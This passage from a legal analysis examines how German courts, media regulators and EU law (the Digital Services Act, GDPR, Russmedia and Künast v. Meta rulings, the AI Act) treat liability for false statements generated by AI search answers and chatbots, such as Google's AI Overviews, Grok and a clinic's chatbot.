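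For the same reason, the Blogspan post goes too far when it describes a Munich court as helping companies falsely accused in AI Overviews and a Berlin court as refusing to help them. The Berlin case did not involve such a company.

SKW Schwarz makes the reconciliation look a little too easy, because it credits the Berlin court with finding that a link supports each statement in the overview. The judges mentioned numerous links and described the answers as summaries of web pages, but they did not compare the answers with the pages sentence by sentence. Their conclusion did not depend on the summaries being accurate, and they never had to consider a wrong answer.

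### Which parts cannot both stand

The Munich result depends far more than the Berlin result on how the court described Google's AI answers. If the Munich judges had seen the overview as just another format for search results, the lenient rule of 2018 would have applied, and the publishers might have lost. Even if the Berlin judges had accepted that Google writes the answers itself, the perfume company would probably still have lost, because users would not connect Google's business with the perfumes. A higher court could therefore adopt the Munich court's description without overturning the outcome in Berlin.

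The courts' descriptions are harder to reconcile. They conflict over answers that do have sources, not over the invented link between companies, since the Berlin case involved nothing like it. The Munich court held that Google had adopted the complaints in customer reviews by rewording them. The Berlin answers also reworded other people's material, but the judges there found no adoption. Berlin was wrong on this point if rewording is enough for adoption, and Munich was wrong about the reviews if users see a reworded summary as other people's content.

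The two rulings could be reconciled by limiting the Munich passage to AI answers that change the meaning of their sources as well as the wording. The Munich overview had turned scattered complaints into general claims about how the publishers behave, whereas a list of imitation perfumes may add nothing to the pages it came from. That distinction would be sensible, but the Munich judges did not make it. They also treated the overview's own wording and structure as a sign that it was Google's statement, and the perfume answers had some wording and structure of their own, with an introductory explanation and a list of examples.

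The courts also disagree about control. The Munich judges wrote that only Google has influence over the AI and its algorithms, while the Berlin judges wrote that Google does not decisively influence the content. Both could be true if Google controls the design of the system but not particular answers. Trademark law may require control over the particular answer, and Bridgeman expects later cases to depend on whether Google's design choices are enough. The Berlin judges even stated that Google has no influence on the selection of sources. Taken literally, that is difficult to believe, because Google's own ranking system helps to find them. It makes more sense as a finding that nobody had shown Google favouring its advertisers.

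The next court to rule, in Aachen in September, sided with Munich. It applied the Munich reasoning to AI Mode, which the Berlin court had expressly included in its description. Pfitzer mentions no discussion of the Berlin judgment in the Aachen order. The two-to-one split among these regional courts does not settle the matter.

No appeal against the Berlin judgment appears to have been reported by early December 2026, although the Blogspan post had predicted one. The published text omits the parties' names, so an appeal could have gone unnoticed. The perfume company had one month from receiving the written judgment to appeal to the Kammergericht, Berlin's higher regional court. Even without an appeal, the company could still bring an ordinary action, because the judges decided only on interim relief.

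## Other German decisions: Hamburg, Frankfurt, Hamm and the media regulators

Eight months before the Munich judgment, the Regional Court in Hamburg prohibited a false statement by an AI chatbot. Its three-page order deals with the company's liability in two sentences. Between September 2025 and July 2026, courts in Frankfurt and Hamm and Germany's media regulators also ruled on AI texts, but under competition law, unfair competition law and media law. Those laws apply different tests from the Civil Code, so the decisions are of limited use to someone Google's AI has defamed.

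### Hamburg: Grok and a campaign group's money

Grok, a chatbot made by the American company xAI, answers users publicly through its own account on the social network X. On 6 August 2025 it replied to a user with a list of German institutions that it described as heavily dependent on state funding. Most were environmental organisations, but the list also included Campact, an association that runs political campaigns. Grok falsely stated that a high share of Campact's money came from the federal government.

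On 23 September 2025, LG Hamburg (2025) prohibited this claim by interim injunction (file number 324 O 461/25). The published order does not show which of the listed groups applied for the injunction, but Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* identifies the parties as Campact and xAI. Hogan Lovells notes that Campact knew about the claim because the whole exchange was publicly visible on X.

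The court relied on sections 823 and 1004 of the Civil Code, as the Munich and Aachen courts later did, and on the personality right as it applies to associations. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. Because the claim was damaging in its context, xAI had to show that the claim was credible, but it submitted nothing on the point when given the opportunity to comment. The judges therefore called the claim "procedurally untrue", meaning untrue for the purposes of these proceedings. The legal database beck-online prints an AI-written summary above the order that omits this qualification.

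The judges found that AI authorship does not by itself stop people on X from taking Grok's posts as statements of fact. Grok presents its statements to users as based on facts, so the judges expected users to give them particular weight. Google also lost in Munich, where it argued that users know not to trust AI blindly.

The court held that xAI is liable for the posts because it operates the account, and that it had "at any rate" adopted them by presenting them there. Adoption presupposes a third party's statement, but the order does not identify a third party. The words "at any rate" suggest that the judges saw no need to decide whether the posts had been xAI's own statements from the start. The distinction made little difference here because xAI itself runs the account, which carries its product's name. It would matter more for a search engine operator, who can argue that the search engine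 shows other people's pages. The judges did not discuss the supposed sources Grok had named, a television news programme and parliamentary reports.

The court's reasons mention neither the Federal Court of Justice's rulings on Google nor any complaint to xAI before the proceedings. The order is still weak evidence that an AI company is liable from the first false sentence, because xAI offered no defence on the facts. Claimants in Germany also usually send a warning letter first, and the judges may not have mentioned one.

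The dispute was also simpler than the ones about Google because a post on X stays at the same web address, and the judges could identify it by that address and its date. One reason they gave for deciding without a hearing was that the post was still online. They had jurisdiction because the post was in German, addressed German users and concerned a German association. They set the value of the dispute at 10,000 euros, which determines the fees and is not compensation for Campact. According to the database, it is unknown whether the order is final.

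### Hamburg: customer criticism that Google could not source

The second Hamburg order would be more important for Google, but much less is known about it. According to etailment, the court issued an interim injunction on 29 September 2025 (324 O 404/25) over an AI Overview that falsely claimed customers had sharply criticised a company. The company said the claim had no factual basis and asked Google to delete it, but Google did not respond.

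The date and file number are plausible but unconfirmed. The number has the same prefix as the Grok case, and the same chamber of LG Hamburg (2025) issued an order, 324 O 430/25, on the same day in an unrelated dispute between a magazine and a television broadcaster. However, etailment's report came a year after the supposed date and relayed an account by Händlerbund, an association of online retailers. The text of the order does not appear to be publicly available. Vetrugno's list of German rulings on AI liability, compiled after the Munich judgment, includes the Grok order but not this one.

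If etailment's report is accurate, a German court attributed an AI Overview directly to Google eight months before the Munich court did. It also addressed a question the Munich judges left open, whether Google is liable before anyone complains. According to the report, the chamber held that Google is not liable for every error but must check and react once the person concerned has shown specifically that a statement is false. Google had reportedly ignored such a request and could not produce solid sources in court for the alleged criticism.

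The 2013 autocomplete ruling treated the suggestions as Google's own content but made Google liable only once it had been notified. If the Hamburg order did the same, it would show that a court can apply this combination to AI Overviews. But a news summary is a poor basis for deciding whether the judges required a complaint or only mentioned that there had been one. The Aachen order is ambiguous in the same way, although in that case a lawyer has set out the reasoning.

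Etailment also writes that the company must prove the statement false, which is probably easier than it sounds. A company cannot prove that no customer has ever criticised it, but it can open the links beside the overview and show that none of them contains the criticism. In court, the failure to produce sources counted against Google, which is consistent with the burden of proof that the Munich court later applied.

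### Frankfurt: a misleading sentence and the lines below it

The claimants in Frankfurt were doctors who objected to an overview about an operation. The personality right protects people and companies that readers can recognise in a statement. It was a poor basis for a claim because the overview was not about the doctors themselves, so they turned to competition law. Section 19 of the German Act against Restraints of Competition forbids a dominant company from unreasonably obstructing other businesses, and section 33 allows those businesses to sue.

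The overview appeared in response to a search for "penis enlargement". It stated, misleadingly, that surgeons lengthen the organ by severing its hidden inner part and moving that part outwards. Surgeons in fact cut only the ligaments that hold the organ in place, and leave the erectile tissue, blood vessels and nerves intact. The doctors feared that the sentence would scare off patients, and applied for an interim injunction against Google Ireland on 30 July 2025. The Regional Court in Frankfurt refused it on 10 September (2-06 O 271/25).

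PPC Land, which quotes the decision at length, reports that the court accepted part of the doctors' case. Relying on an earlier finding by the Federal Cartel Office, Germany's competition authority, the court agreed that Google dominates the search market. It also considered it sufficiently likely that AI Overviews cause websites to lose visitors, because users have to scroll past them to reach the links and are less inclined to click afterwards. Google replied that total clicks had stayed roughly the same, but the judges pointed out that Google itself had written that people with a quick question may be satisfied with the first answer.

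The claim failed because the judges found the overview's statement "ultimately not false". They conceded that the sentence might alarm someone who read it alone. But the bullet points that followed explained that surgeons lengthen the penis by loosening the ligaments, and gave the technical name of the procedure. The judges reasoned that someone who reads the whole text understands what is cut and what is not.

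heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* describes this slightly differently, as an error that the context made too minor to justify an injunction. On that version, a court might tolerate a false sentence in an AI Overview if it does little damage. The words PPC Land quotes point to a narrower ruling, that the overview as a whole did not make a false statement.

The Frankfurt decision is compatible with the headline rule that the Munich judges borrowed from newspaper cases, because the correction was in the same overview, a few lines further down, and not behind a link. Google can therefore expect a court to read the whole overview before judging one sentence in it. This helps Google when an overview is badly worded, but not when all of it is about the wrong person.

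People may not read these texts as patiently as the judges assumed. The court had just found that users tend to read no further than the overview, and some may read only its first sentence. Still, if courts judged every sentence separately, they would have to prohibit many texts that mislead hardly anyone.

Although the doctors lost, the court considered it "entirely possible" that an objectively incorrect AI Overview could unreasonably obstruct a business. It considered false health information particularly dangerous and applied the strict standards of accuracy and clarity that German courts use for medical advertising. A manufacturer could use this approach if an overview invented a side effect of its product without mentioning the company. According to PPC Land, medical professionals have practically no chance of emergency relief if an overview is merely confusing, but they may get it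 if they can show a clear falsehood that remains when the whole text is read. A wrong success rate could qualify if nothing else in the overview corrects it. Besides the false statement, the claimant would have to prove that a dominant company had unreasonably obstructed them, which the Civil Code does not require.

The two reports also disagree about whose statement the overview was. According to PPC Land, the court rejected Google's argument that it only displays third-party information, but according to heise online, the judges left this open. PPC Land's own quotations support heise online's version. The judges called the overview a "conglomerate" that Google generates with its own techniques, and they doubted Google's claim that it has no influence on the output. These remarks strongly suggest the position that the Munich court later took, but they did not decide the question. Vetrugno's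 statement that the court "admitted such liability in principle" is therefore correct only for competition law.

The doctors' second argument relied on the EU's Digital Markets Act, which forbids "gatekeepers", very large platforms designated by the European Commission, from ranking their own services above those of others. The judges called the submissions on this point "disappointingly shallow". They classified an AI Overview as a search result, not a separate Google product, because it responds to a query and uses pages from Google's index. They also found that it did not steer patients to a rival clinic that cooperates with Google. The judges called it a search result under the Act even though they suspected that Google composes the text. The Berlin court's use of the same label in a trademark case is therefore a weak argument in a defamation case.

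The decision concerned only interim relief, so the doctors could still bring an ordinary action. Heise online mentions no appeal.

### Hamm: a clinic's own chatbot

The Hamm judgment concerns a business, rather than a platform, that used a chatbot on its own website. Aesthetify, a company in Recklinghausen, offers minimally invasive cosmetic treatments. Its two managing directors are doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". On 3 April 2025, in response to three questions about their qualifications, the company's chatbot falsely described them as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then in aesthetic medicine, and finally in aesthetic treatments. Neither man had completed specialist training, and the last two specialist titles do not exist in Germany.

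The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sent a warning letter a week later. Aesthetify immediately switched the chatbot off, then had it reprogrammed with an instruction to answer neutrally when asked about specialists and a filter that suppresses the word. It admitted what it called a regrettable technical oversight, but refused to sign a declaration or to pay 260 euros for the letter. The association sued, and the Higher Regional Court in Hamm ruled for it on every point on 12 May 2026 (4 UKl 3/25, published by the association).

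The first answer may be another case of a correct fact attached to the wrong person. Aesthetify's website had once advertised that doctors on its staff, some of whom have since left, were specialists in plastic surgery, but it had never said this of the managing directors. According to the company, the chatbot drew only on the company's own web pages and FAQs. If so, it may have transferred the employees' qualification to the directors, or it may just have repeated the title from the user's question. The judges did not examine what caused the error, and wrote only that such a chatbot could hallucinate.

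The legal basis was section 5 of the Act against Unfair Competition, which prohibits misleading commercial conduct, including false claims about a trader's qualifications. The court rejected Aesthetify's argument that the chatbot's answers were not its conduct because the system works autonomously and no human had decided what it would write. A business can also act through software, as the Federal Court of Justice had held in 2021 about a program that assembled contracts from a customer's answers. The judges acknowledged that the earlier program had used text written by people, which the chatbot perhaps did not, but they saw no legal difference. Aesthetify had decided to use the chatbot, had set its limits, and could change them.

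As evidence of this control, the judges cited how easily the company had stopped the false answers. That evidence is only partly convincing. It shows that the operator can prevent a particular false statement once it knows what to look for, but a filter that blocks a word does not make a chatbot truthful. The judges also considered it irrelevant that nobody can trace how the system arrives at an answer. Their view of control conflicts in spirit with the Berlin ruling three weeks later, which found that Google had no decisive influence over its AI's texts, though trademark law has its own test for control.

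Aesthetify also cited the 2013 autocomplete ruling, arguing that it had breached no duty to check because it could not have foreseen the answers. The court rejected this argument for two reasons. First, the Federal Court of Justice no longer uses the category of the disturber in unfair competition law, so the conditions for disturber liability do not apply. Second, a duty to supervise concerns possible violations by third parties, and a chatbot is not a third party. Aesthetify was therefore liable for its own misleading conduct from the first wrong answer, before anyone had complained.

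The Hamm court discussed a duty only in its alternative reasoning, although Vetrugno describes it as having based one on unfair competition law. In that reasoning, the judges assumed for the sake of argument that Aesthetify was right about the applicable rules. Even then, they wrote, the company should have made sure before launching the chatbot that it gave no false information about its doctors' specialist titles. People considering cosmetic surgery obviously want to know whether the surgeon is a specialist, and the company itself advertised these titles when its doctors held them. Health services must meet particularly strict standards, and the error would have been easy to prevent.

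Google could not comply with such a duty in the same way. A clinic knows its own doctors and can test a chatbot with the few questions most patients will ask, but Google cannot foresee which of millions of names someone will combine with "scam" or "dismissal". The court's main reasoning is also hard to apply to Google, because the court expressly distinguished unfair competition from personality rights cases such as the autocomplete ruling. The Hamm ruling is therefore weak support for holding Google liable before it receives a complaint. It better supports the more basic point that a company cannot disown a text merely because its software wrote it.

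The judges' view of users also fits the later Munich reasoning. Aesthetify had argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and will check the answers. The court knew of no general experience to support this and thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a human's. It added that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if customers distrusted them.

The court left open whether an operator is liable for false answers that a user provokes with a slanted question, which could become important for search engines. It did not consider "Are Rick and Nick specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery?" slanted. A search for a company's name and "scam" is closer to a slanted question, and Google could argue that the user had asked for an accusation. That argument would have been harder to make in the Munich case, where Google's own autocomplete had suggested "scam".

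Unlike the other German rulings on AI texts from 2025 and 2026, the Hamm judgment came from a higher regional court after full proceedings. By law, consumer associations' actions of this kind start at that level. The judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the case as not yet final in June. Vetrugno expects the Federal Court of Justice to take up the question, but Aesthetify first had to file an appeal within one month of being served the full judgment, and no later than six months after the court pronounced it. By December 2026, either Aesthetify has appealed or the judgment is final, but there appears to be no report of which.

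An appeal might not settle much for Google. At the Federal Court of Justice, the First Civil Senate handles unfair competition, while the Sixth Civil Senate decided the autocomplete and search results cases. The First Senate could confirm that a chatbot's answers are its operator's own conduct without addressing the rules on disturbers.

### The media regulators' decisions on Google and Perplexity

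On 14 July 2026 Germany's media regulators announced that AI search engines and chatbots are content providers. The first such services to which they applied German media law were Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity, an American chatbot with its own AI-written news page. The responsible body is the Commission for Licensing and Supervision (Kommission für Zulassung und Aufsicht, ZAK), through which the 14 state media authorities jointly supervise nationwide private broadcasters and online media. Politik & Kultur's *Auch die KI hat ihre Grenzen* reports that the authority for Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein investigated Google and the one for Berlin and Brandenburg investigated Perplexity. Both investigations began early in the year, months before the Munich judgment.

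The commission applied the State Media Treaty (Medienstaatsvertrag), an agreement between the German states. The treaty regulates "media intermediaries", services that select, arrange or give access to other people's journalism. They must disclose how they do this and may not discriminate against journalistic content. These rules protect media diversity, not the reputation of people who appear in an answer.

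Reuters' *KI-Suche fällt unter deutsches Medienrecht* (2026) reports that the commission found AI Overviews so prominent that users have more trouble finding the ordinary list of links. Since the commission regards the overviews as Google's own content, it concluded that Google was favouring itself over the publishers listed below them, which the treaty forbids. It also accused Google of breaching the transparency rules. The findings against Perplexity were more modest. The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law* reports that the company had not appointed a representative in Germany or provided the required transparency information.

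The commission gave these services two roles. They are content providers because they write the answers, and intermediaries because the links they attach influence which other pages people find. One service can have both roles, as a newspaper that also ran a search engine would. But the accusation of discrimination depends on the service being a content provider. If an AI Overview is just a new format for search results, as the Berlin court held, then Google has rearranged its results rather than placed its own content above them. The Frankfurt court rejected the doctors' complaint of self-preference for much the same reason, though under the Digital Markets Act. An administrative court reviewing the commission's decision would have to decide whether the Media Treaty requires a different view.

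The regulators based their position on authorship on a legal opinion they had commissioned and published, *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen* by the law professors Oster and Busch (2026). According to Hardwareluxx's *KI-Zusammenfassungen*, the opinion treats AI answers as the provider's own content both when the system has invented something and when it condenses or mixes material from several sources. It makes an exception only if users can clearly see that the service is reproducing somebody else's content unchanged.

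The professors' test is broader than the Munich and Aachen cases required, because the answers in those cases contained claims that their sources did not. Under this test, Google would be the author even of an accurate summary, because it has reworded the original. The test is easy to apply, since nobody has to compare an overview with its sources to decide whose content it is. But it comes from an opinion written for one side of the dispute, and no German supreme court has ruled on how media law classifies AI search. The commission's statement that the EU's hosting exemption does not cover AI answers is a regulator's view, and courts can reject it.

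The practical effect is limited so far. The Decoder reports that the decisions formally establish breaches under section 109 of the treaty and are immediately enforceable, so an appeal does not automatically suspend them. None of the reports mentions a fine. The decisions give people defamed by an AI Overview no new claim, because the commission did not examine whether any particular answer was false, and its classification does not bind the civil courts. The Decoder also doubts that more prominent links would help publishers much, because few readers click on them.

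Both companies had one month to appeal. Google immediately said it would appeal and told Reuters that the commission had failed to recognise how people's search habits were changing. Perplexity did not comment on the decision itself but said it complied with EU privacy law, according to Reuters' *German media regulator says Google's AI Overviews subject to German media law*. The commission had not accused it of violating privacy law. No court decision on an appeal appears to have been reported by early December 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Commission on Licensing and Supervision issued decision finding German media law applicable* lists the Google decision as in force.

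The states may change the rules before the courts have interpreted the existing ones. In September 2026, taz's *Staatsvertrag zu KI-Plattformen* (2026) reported that the states were planning a new media treaty to regulate providers of AI-based information systems. Oster and Busch had recommended a separate legal category for AI search engines. Such a category could settle how prominently Google has to display links to journalism, but a company or doctor would still need the Civil Code to stop a false answer.

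## The EU rules that could settle the question

EU law prevails over conflicting German law, so if the EU's Digital Services Act protected Google from liability for AI answers, German courts could not hold Google liable by calling those answers its own statements. No EU court appears to have decided whether the Act gives Google that protection. In October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's top court about a related dispute, but that case concerns data protection law and posts by Facebook users.

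### The exemptions in the Digital Services Act

The Act dates from 2022 and took over exemptions that online services had enjoyed since 2000 under the EU's e-Commerce Directive.

| Article | Activity | Main conditions | Fit with an AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (mere conduit) | Transmitting a user's information through a network | The provider does not start the transmission, choose the recipient, or select or change the information | Poor, because Google's system selects and rewords |
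| 5 (caching) | Storing a user's information briefly so that it reaches others faster | Among others, the provider does not change the information | Poor, because Google's system rewords |
| 6 (hosting) | Storing information at a user's request | The provider does not know of the illegal content, or removes it quickly after learning of it | Disputed |

All three articles concern information provided by a "recipient of the service", in effect a user. The Act's preamble adds that a provider loses the protection if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of the information or control over it. The exemptions also do not cover information that comes from the provider itself. The dispute about AI answers therefore depends on who supplied the information in them.

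Even a list of links does not fit these articles well, because Google's crawler collects web pages without their owners asking Google to store anything. The preamble lists search engines among the services that may qualify, but the classification depends on the individual case. The classification has mattered less for links in Germany because the lenient rule of 2018 comes from German case law on disturbers and does not depend on Article 6.

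### How the Munich court applied the Act

LG München I dealt with the Act at two points. It first held that the Act did not displace the German claim to stop a statement. Article 6 only limits liability, and its fourth paragraph leaves courts free to order a provider to end or prevent an infringement. The judges wrote that this applies above all to civil claims for an order to stop, and cited a March 2025 decision by the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt.

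The judges found that the AI Overview was Google's own content and concluded from this, in half a sentence, that Google could not rely on the Act's hosting exemption because it had not acted merely as a host. They did not separately examine the other two exemptions, in Articles 4 and 5, although the publishers had argued that none of the three applied.

Under the Act, the Munich order could therefore stand even if the judges were wrong about authorship. Google would still benefit from being a host, because the German rules on indirect disturbers would then decide the case, and Google had argued that the infringement was not obvious. The exemption matters most for damages. A host owes no compensation for an illegal text if it didn't know about the text and had no reason to, but a negligent author does. No German court has yet had to decide this for an AI answer in search, because the claimants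 in Munich and Aachen asked only for an order to stop.

### The argument that an AI answer is other people's information

Google's claim that it only displays third parties' data automatically has more merit than the Munich court's short treatment of the Act suggests. The exemptions exist because a company that processes huge amounts of material automatically cannot know everything in it, and Google knows no more about the wording of an AI answer than about that of a page in its index.

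The EU court has also tolerated a good deal of automatic processing. In *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, Woods (2025) reads the court's 2021 judgment on YouTube and the file host Cyando as suggesting that a service can remain neutral even if it curates content automatically. Advising the court in a later case about an online marketplace, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar thought the operator could claim the exemption if its role was neutral and purely technical, according to a summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union. Google could argue that a language model is technical too. Few people would call a translation company the author of a web page because its software changed every word.

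The argument is strongest when the summary is accurate. Suppose a newspaper wrongly reports that a builder has gone bankrupt, and an AI Overview rephrases the report and links to the article. The builder can sue the newspaper and tell Google about the mistake. If Google were liable even before it was told, it would have a reason to stop summarising journalism about anybody who might object.

The wording of the Act is still a problem for Google. The newspaper did not ask Google to store a summary, and Articles 4 and 5 do not allow the provider to change the information. To exempt Google, a court would have to rely more on the purpose of the exemptions than on their text. In *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the law firm SKW Schwarz expects that independent processing of search results can be enough for direct liability, even if the AI has invented nothing.

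The argument fails when the connection is invented. None of the pages under the Munich overview connected the publishers with the other companies, so the pages did not provide that information. The user did not provide it either, because somebody who types a shop's name and "scam" is asking a question. Google's ignorance does not help, because ignorance only matters if the information came from somebody else.

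The Aachen answer is slightly harder because both parts of it came from outside Google. The user typed the doctor's name, and newspapers had reported on another man's criminal case. But only Google's system made the false claim connecting the doctor to that case.

A court could therefore protect Google from liability for one sentence of an answer but not for the next. This approach would be awkward but workable, since Google can compare each sentence with the linked pages. It would also leave open how to treat the customer reviews in the Munich case, which the overview had turned into general claims about the publishers.

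The European Commission, which supervises the largest search engines under the Act, appears not to have said publicly whether the exemptions cover AI answers. In March 2024 it asked Google Search, Bing and several social networks how they dealt with the risks of generative AI, including false information. In December 2025 it opened a competition investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Neither step settles whether a person defamed by an AI answer can sue.

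### Why data protection law may help a doctor but not a publisher

The General Data Protection Regulation would have taken precedence over German law in Munich, the judges noted, if the claimants had been natural persons.

The Aachen doctor is a natural person, and a false statement about him is still personal data. Otherwise, the regulation's right to correct inaccurate data would be pointless. Article 5 requires a controller, the person or company that decides why and how to process the data, to keep the data accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay. Articles 16 and 17 give the person concerned a right to correction and, on certain grounds, to erasure. Google's refusal to act on the doctor's complaint is hard to reconcile with the duty to take every reasonable step.

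The doctor could also win compensation more easily under data protection law than under the Civil Code. Article 82 of the GDPR lets anyone harmed by a breach of the regulation claim compensation, including for non-financial harm. He would have to prove fault under the Civil Code, but under Article 82 the controller is liable unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible.

Google argued in Munich that it was not the controller. That argument is weak even for a search engine, because the EU court held in its 2014 *Google Spain* ruling that the operator is a controller, separately from the publisher, when it finds, indexes and lists pages containing personal data. Google has more control over an AI answer, since it also chooses the model and the instructions for summarising.

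Even if Google is a controller, it remains open when it has to act. In a 2022 judgment on ordinary search results, the EU court held that a person who wants a result removed because the page is wrong must submit evidence that the information is manifestly inaccurate, and that the operator does not have to investigate on its own. This resembles the German rule of 2018, and Google would no doubt rely on the judgment. But the court was dealing with pages that other people had written. There is less reason to excuse Google from checking when the error arose in its own system and no linked page contains it.

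Erasure is also difficult because the system writes each answer afresh. There may be no stored sentence to delete, and deleting a saved copy does not stop the next false answer. In September 2025 the EU court held, in a case against the German bank Quirin, that the regulation itself does not entitle people to an order preventing future unlawful processing, although member states may provide for one. The doctor may therefore have to rely on the Civil Code even if Google has broken data protection law.

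In 2020 the Federal Court of Justice held that a man who wanted Google to remove search results could not rely on German law, because the regulation is exhaustive on that question. Google could make the same argument against the Aachen order, which is based on the Civil Code. The Quirin judgment weakens that argument because it leaves room for injunctions under national law. Google might also prefer not to raise it, because the regulation requires accuracy and puts the burden of proof on the controller.

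### Russmedia: an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace

The Court of Justice of the European Union issued its latest major ruling on platforms and personal data on 2 December 2025. The case concerned an advertisement that an unidentified person placed on the Romanian site publi24.ro on 1 August 2018. It falsely stated that a woman was offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The site's operator, Russmedia Digital, removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), a first court awarded the woman 7,000 euros, but a second ruled for Russmedia on the ground that it was merely a host. A third court then asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

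Russmedia had behaved well under the old approach, because it did not know about the advertisement and acted almost at once when it found out. The EU court still held that the company was a controller. *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment* (Korpisaari, 2026) describes the company as a joint controller with the user who posted the advertisement.

Under the judges' broad test, anyone who influences the processing of personal data for their own purposes, and so helps determine its purposes and means, can be a controller. Russmedia's terms of use allowed it to copy, change, translate and pass on the advertisements, so it was not publishing them solely on the advertisers' behalf. It also set the rules for distributing them and let people advertise anonymously. Woods thinks the court listed these features as alternatives, any of which might be enough. The law firm Reed Smith finds it unclear how much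 the ruling depended on Russmedia's unusually broad terms, and thinks platforms with narrower terms could argue that they are not controllers.

Before publication, Russmedia must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as data about a person's sex life, and check whether the advertiser is the person the data is about. If not, it must refuse the advertisement unless that person has explicitly consented or another exception applies. It must also take measures to keep other sites from copying such advertisements. The court added that this does not amount to general monitoring, which EU law forbids governments from imposing on hosts. Woods points out that the court did not explain why, although an operator can hardly find the sensitive advertisements without scanning all of them.

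Russmedia could not use the hosting exemption against these duties. According to eucrim's *ECJ Strengthened Data Protection on Online Marketplaces*, the court reached this conclusion by reading the e-Commerce Directive and the data protection regulation together. The directive excludes data protection from its scope, whereas the Digital Services Act provides instead that it does not affect data protection law. Woods is unsure whether the change of wording makes a difference, while Reed Smith writes that Article 6 of the Act is no defence either. Reed Smith is probably right, because an exemption that cancelled a controller's duties would affect data protection law. Both accept that the ruling concerns data protection duties, and Woods notes that it does not remove a host's immunity from other claims, such as defamation.

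The ruling makes authorship less important for AI answers. Russmedia was responsible for an advertisement written entirely by somebody else. Even if Google persuaded a court that an AI answer consists entirely of other people's information, Google could still be the controller, and the hosting exemption would not protect it from a claim based on inaccuracy. The court also treated the claim about the woman's sex life as sensitive data even though it was false. The false report that the doctor had committed a sexual offence might count as sensitive for the same reason, and a separate article of the regulation restricts the use of data about criminal convictions.

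Google would not necessarily have to check every AI answer before showing it. In 2019 the EU court held that the restrictions on sensitive data apply to a search engine only within its responsibilities and powers, which in practice means after the person concerned has asked for removal. A marketplace receives an advertisement before publishing it and can ask the advertiser for identification, whereas Google has only a second or two before showing an answer and has nobody to ask. A court would have to decide whether AI search resembles the marketplace or the index of links, which is much the same choice the judges in Munich and Berlin faced.

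### Künast v. Meta: a false quotation and its variants

The Federal Court of Justice has doubts about how widely Russmedia applies. They arose in a case that the Green politician Renate Künast brought against Facebook's owner, Meta. For years Facebook users have shared her picture with the invented quotation "Integration starts with you, as a German, learning Turkish". She actually said, on a television programme in 2010, that integration starts with remembering a person's name. She was talking to the author Thilo Sarrazin, who had just got another guest's name wrong (Nicolaus, 2026, *Künast-Klage gegen Meta*).

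Künast sued in April 2021. Meta deleted the original picture, but she wants it to find and delete all variants with essentially the same content, without her having to report each address, and to pay her at least 10,000 euros. In 2024, the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt upheld her claim for an order but refused the money. The Federal Court of Justice heard the case in February 2025 and waited for the Russmedia judgment because, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explains, that case also concerned checks before publication and measures against copying. The law firm Loschelder expected the Russmedia judgment to affect the outcome (*EuGH*, 2026).

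On 27 October 2026 the German judges referred the case to the EU court instead of deciding it (VI ZR 64/24). They doubt that Russmedia and other EU rulings apply to a social network. Among other things, they want to know whether Meta is fully responsible under data protection law and whether the exemptions in the e-Commerce Directive cover it, according to dpa's *Künast-Klage gegen Meta*.

In Russmedia, the EU court required a marketplace to check advertisements before publication and protect them against copying, but not to search for reworded versions. The marketplace took free advertisements as well as paid ones. Knapp (2026), in *Rechtsstreit zwischen Facebook und Künast wird dem EuGH vorgelegt*, therefore overstates the ruling by reporting for Reuters that the court has so far required an active search for variants only from platforms that publish advertisements for payment. Meta says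 that such a search cannot be automated and that employees would have to do it by hand.

Künast's lawyer, Chan-jo Jun, told Nicolaus that a favourable EU ruling would matter much more than a German one, because courts in other countries would follow it. Josephine Ballon of HateAid, an organisation that supports the lawsuit, said social networks could then no longer deny all responsibility for content. An EU ruling does bind other national courts that face a similar question. But Jun and Ballon are on Künast's side, and the judges in Luxembourg may well give a narrower answer. References of this kind usually take more than a year.

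If the EU court holds Meta fully responsible for users' posts, Google could hardly claim to be less responsible for text its own system generated. A person like the Aachen doctor could then bring a data protection claim without having to argue about whose statement the answer was. The ruling might also show whether this responsibility begins before anyone complains, which the Munich court left open. It could still limit the responsibility to sensitive data, depending on the court's reasons.

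A ruling in Meta's favour would help Google less. Every version of the Künast picture came from a Facebook user, so the court has no reason to consider a statement that no user made. It could confirm that a host keeps its exemption without deciding whether AI answers count as hosted content. Whichever side wins, companies would gain nothing directly from the data protection part of the ruling. German courts would also still have to decide whether a machine's wording counts as its operator's own statement under the Civil Code.

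### The AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive

The Munich judges did not apply the EU's AI Act, but they called Google a "provider" as the Act defines the term, as Vetrugno points out. The classification adds little to their reasoning on liability because it determines who must fulfil the Act's own duties. Those duties include telling people when they are dealing with an AI and marking its output as artificial, but such a label does not correct a false accusation, and the Act gives the victim no claim to compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in damages cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

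The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even when they are not at fault. But it covers only death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. Under its preamble, purely financial losses and privacy violations are not grounds for a claim, and information is not a product. The Munich publishers could not use the directive because only natural persons can claim. Someone who fell ill after an AI falsely called them a criminal might try, but would have to show that the software was defective and that the claim concerned more than the content of a text.

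## What an order to stop demands of a system that rewrites every answer

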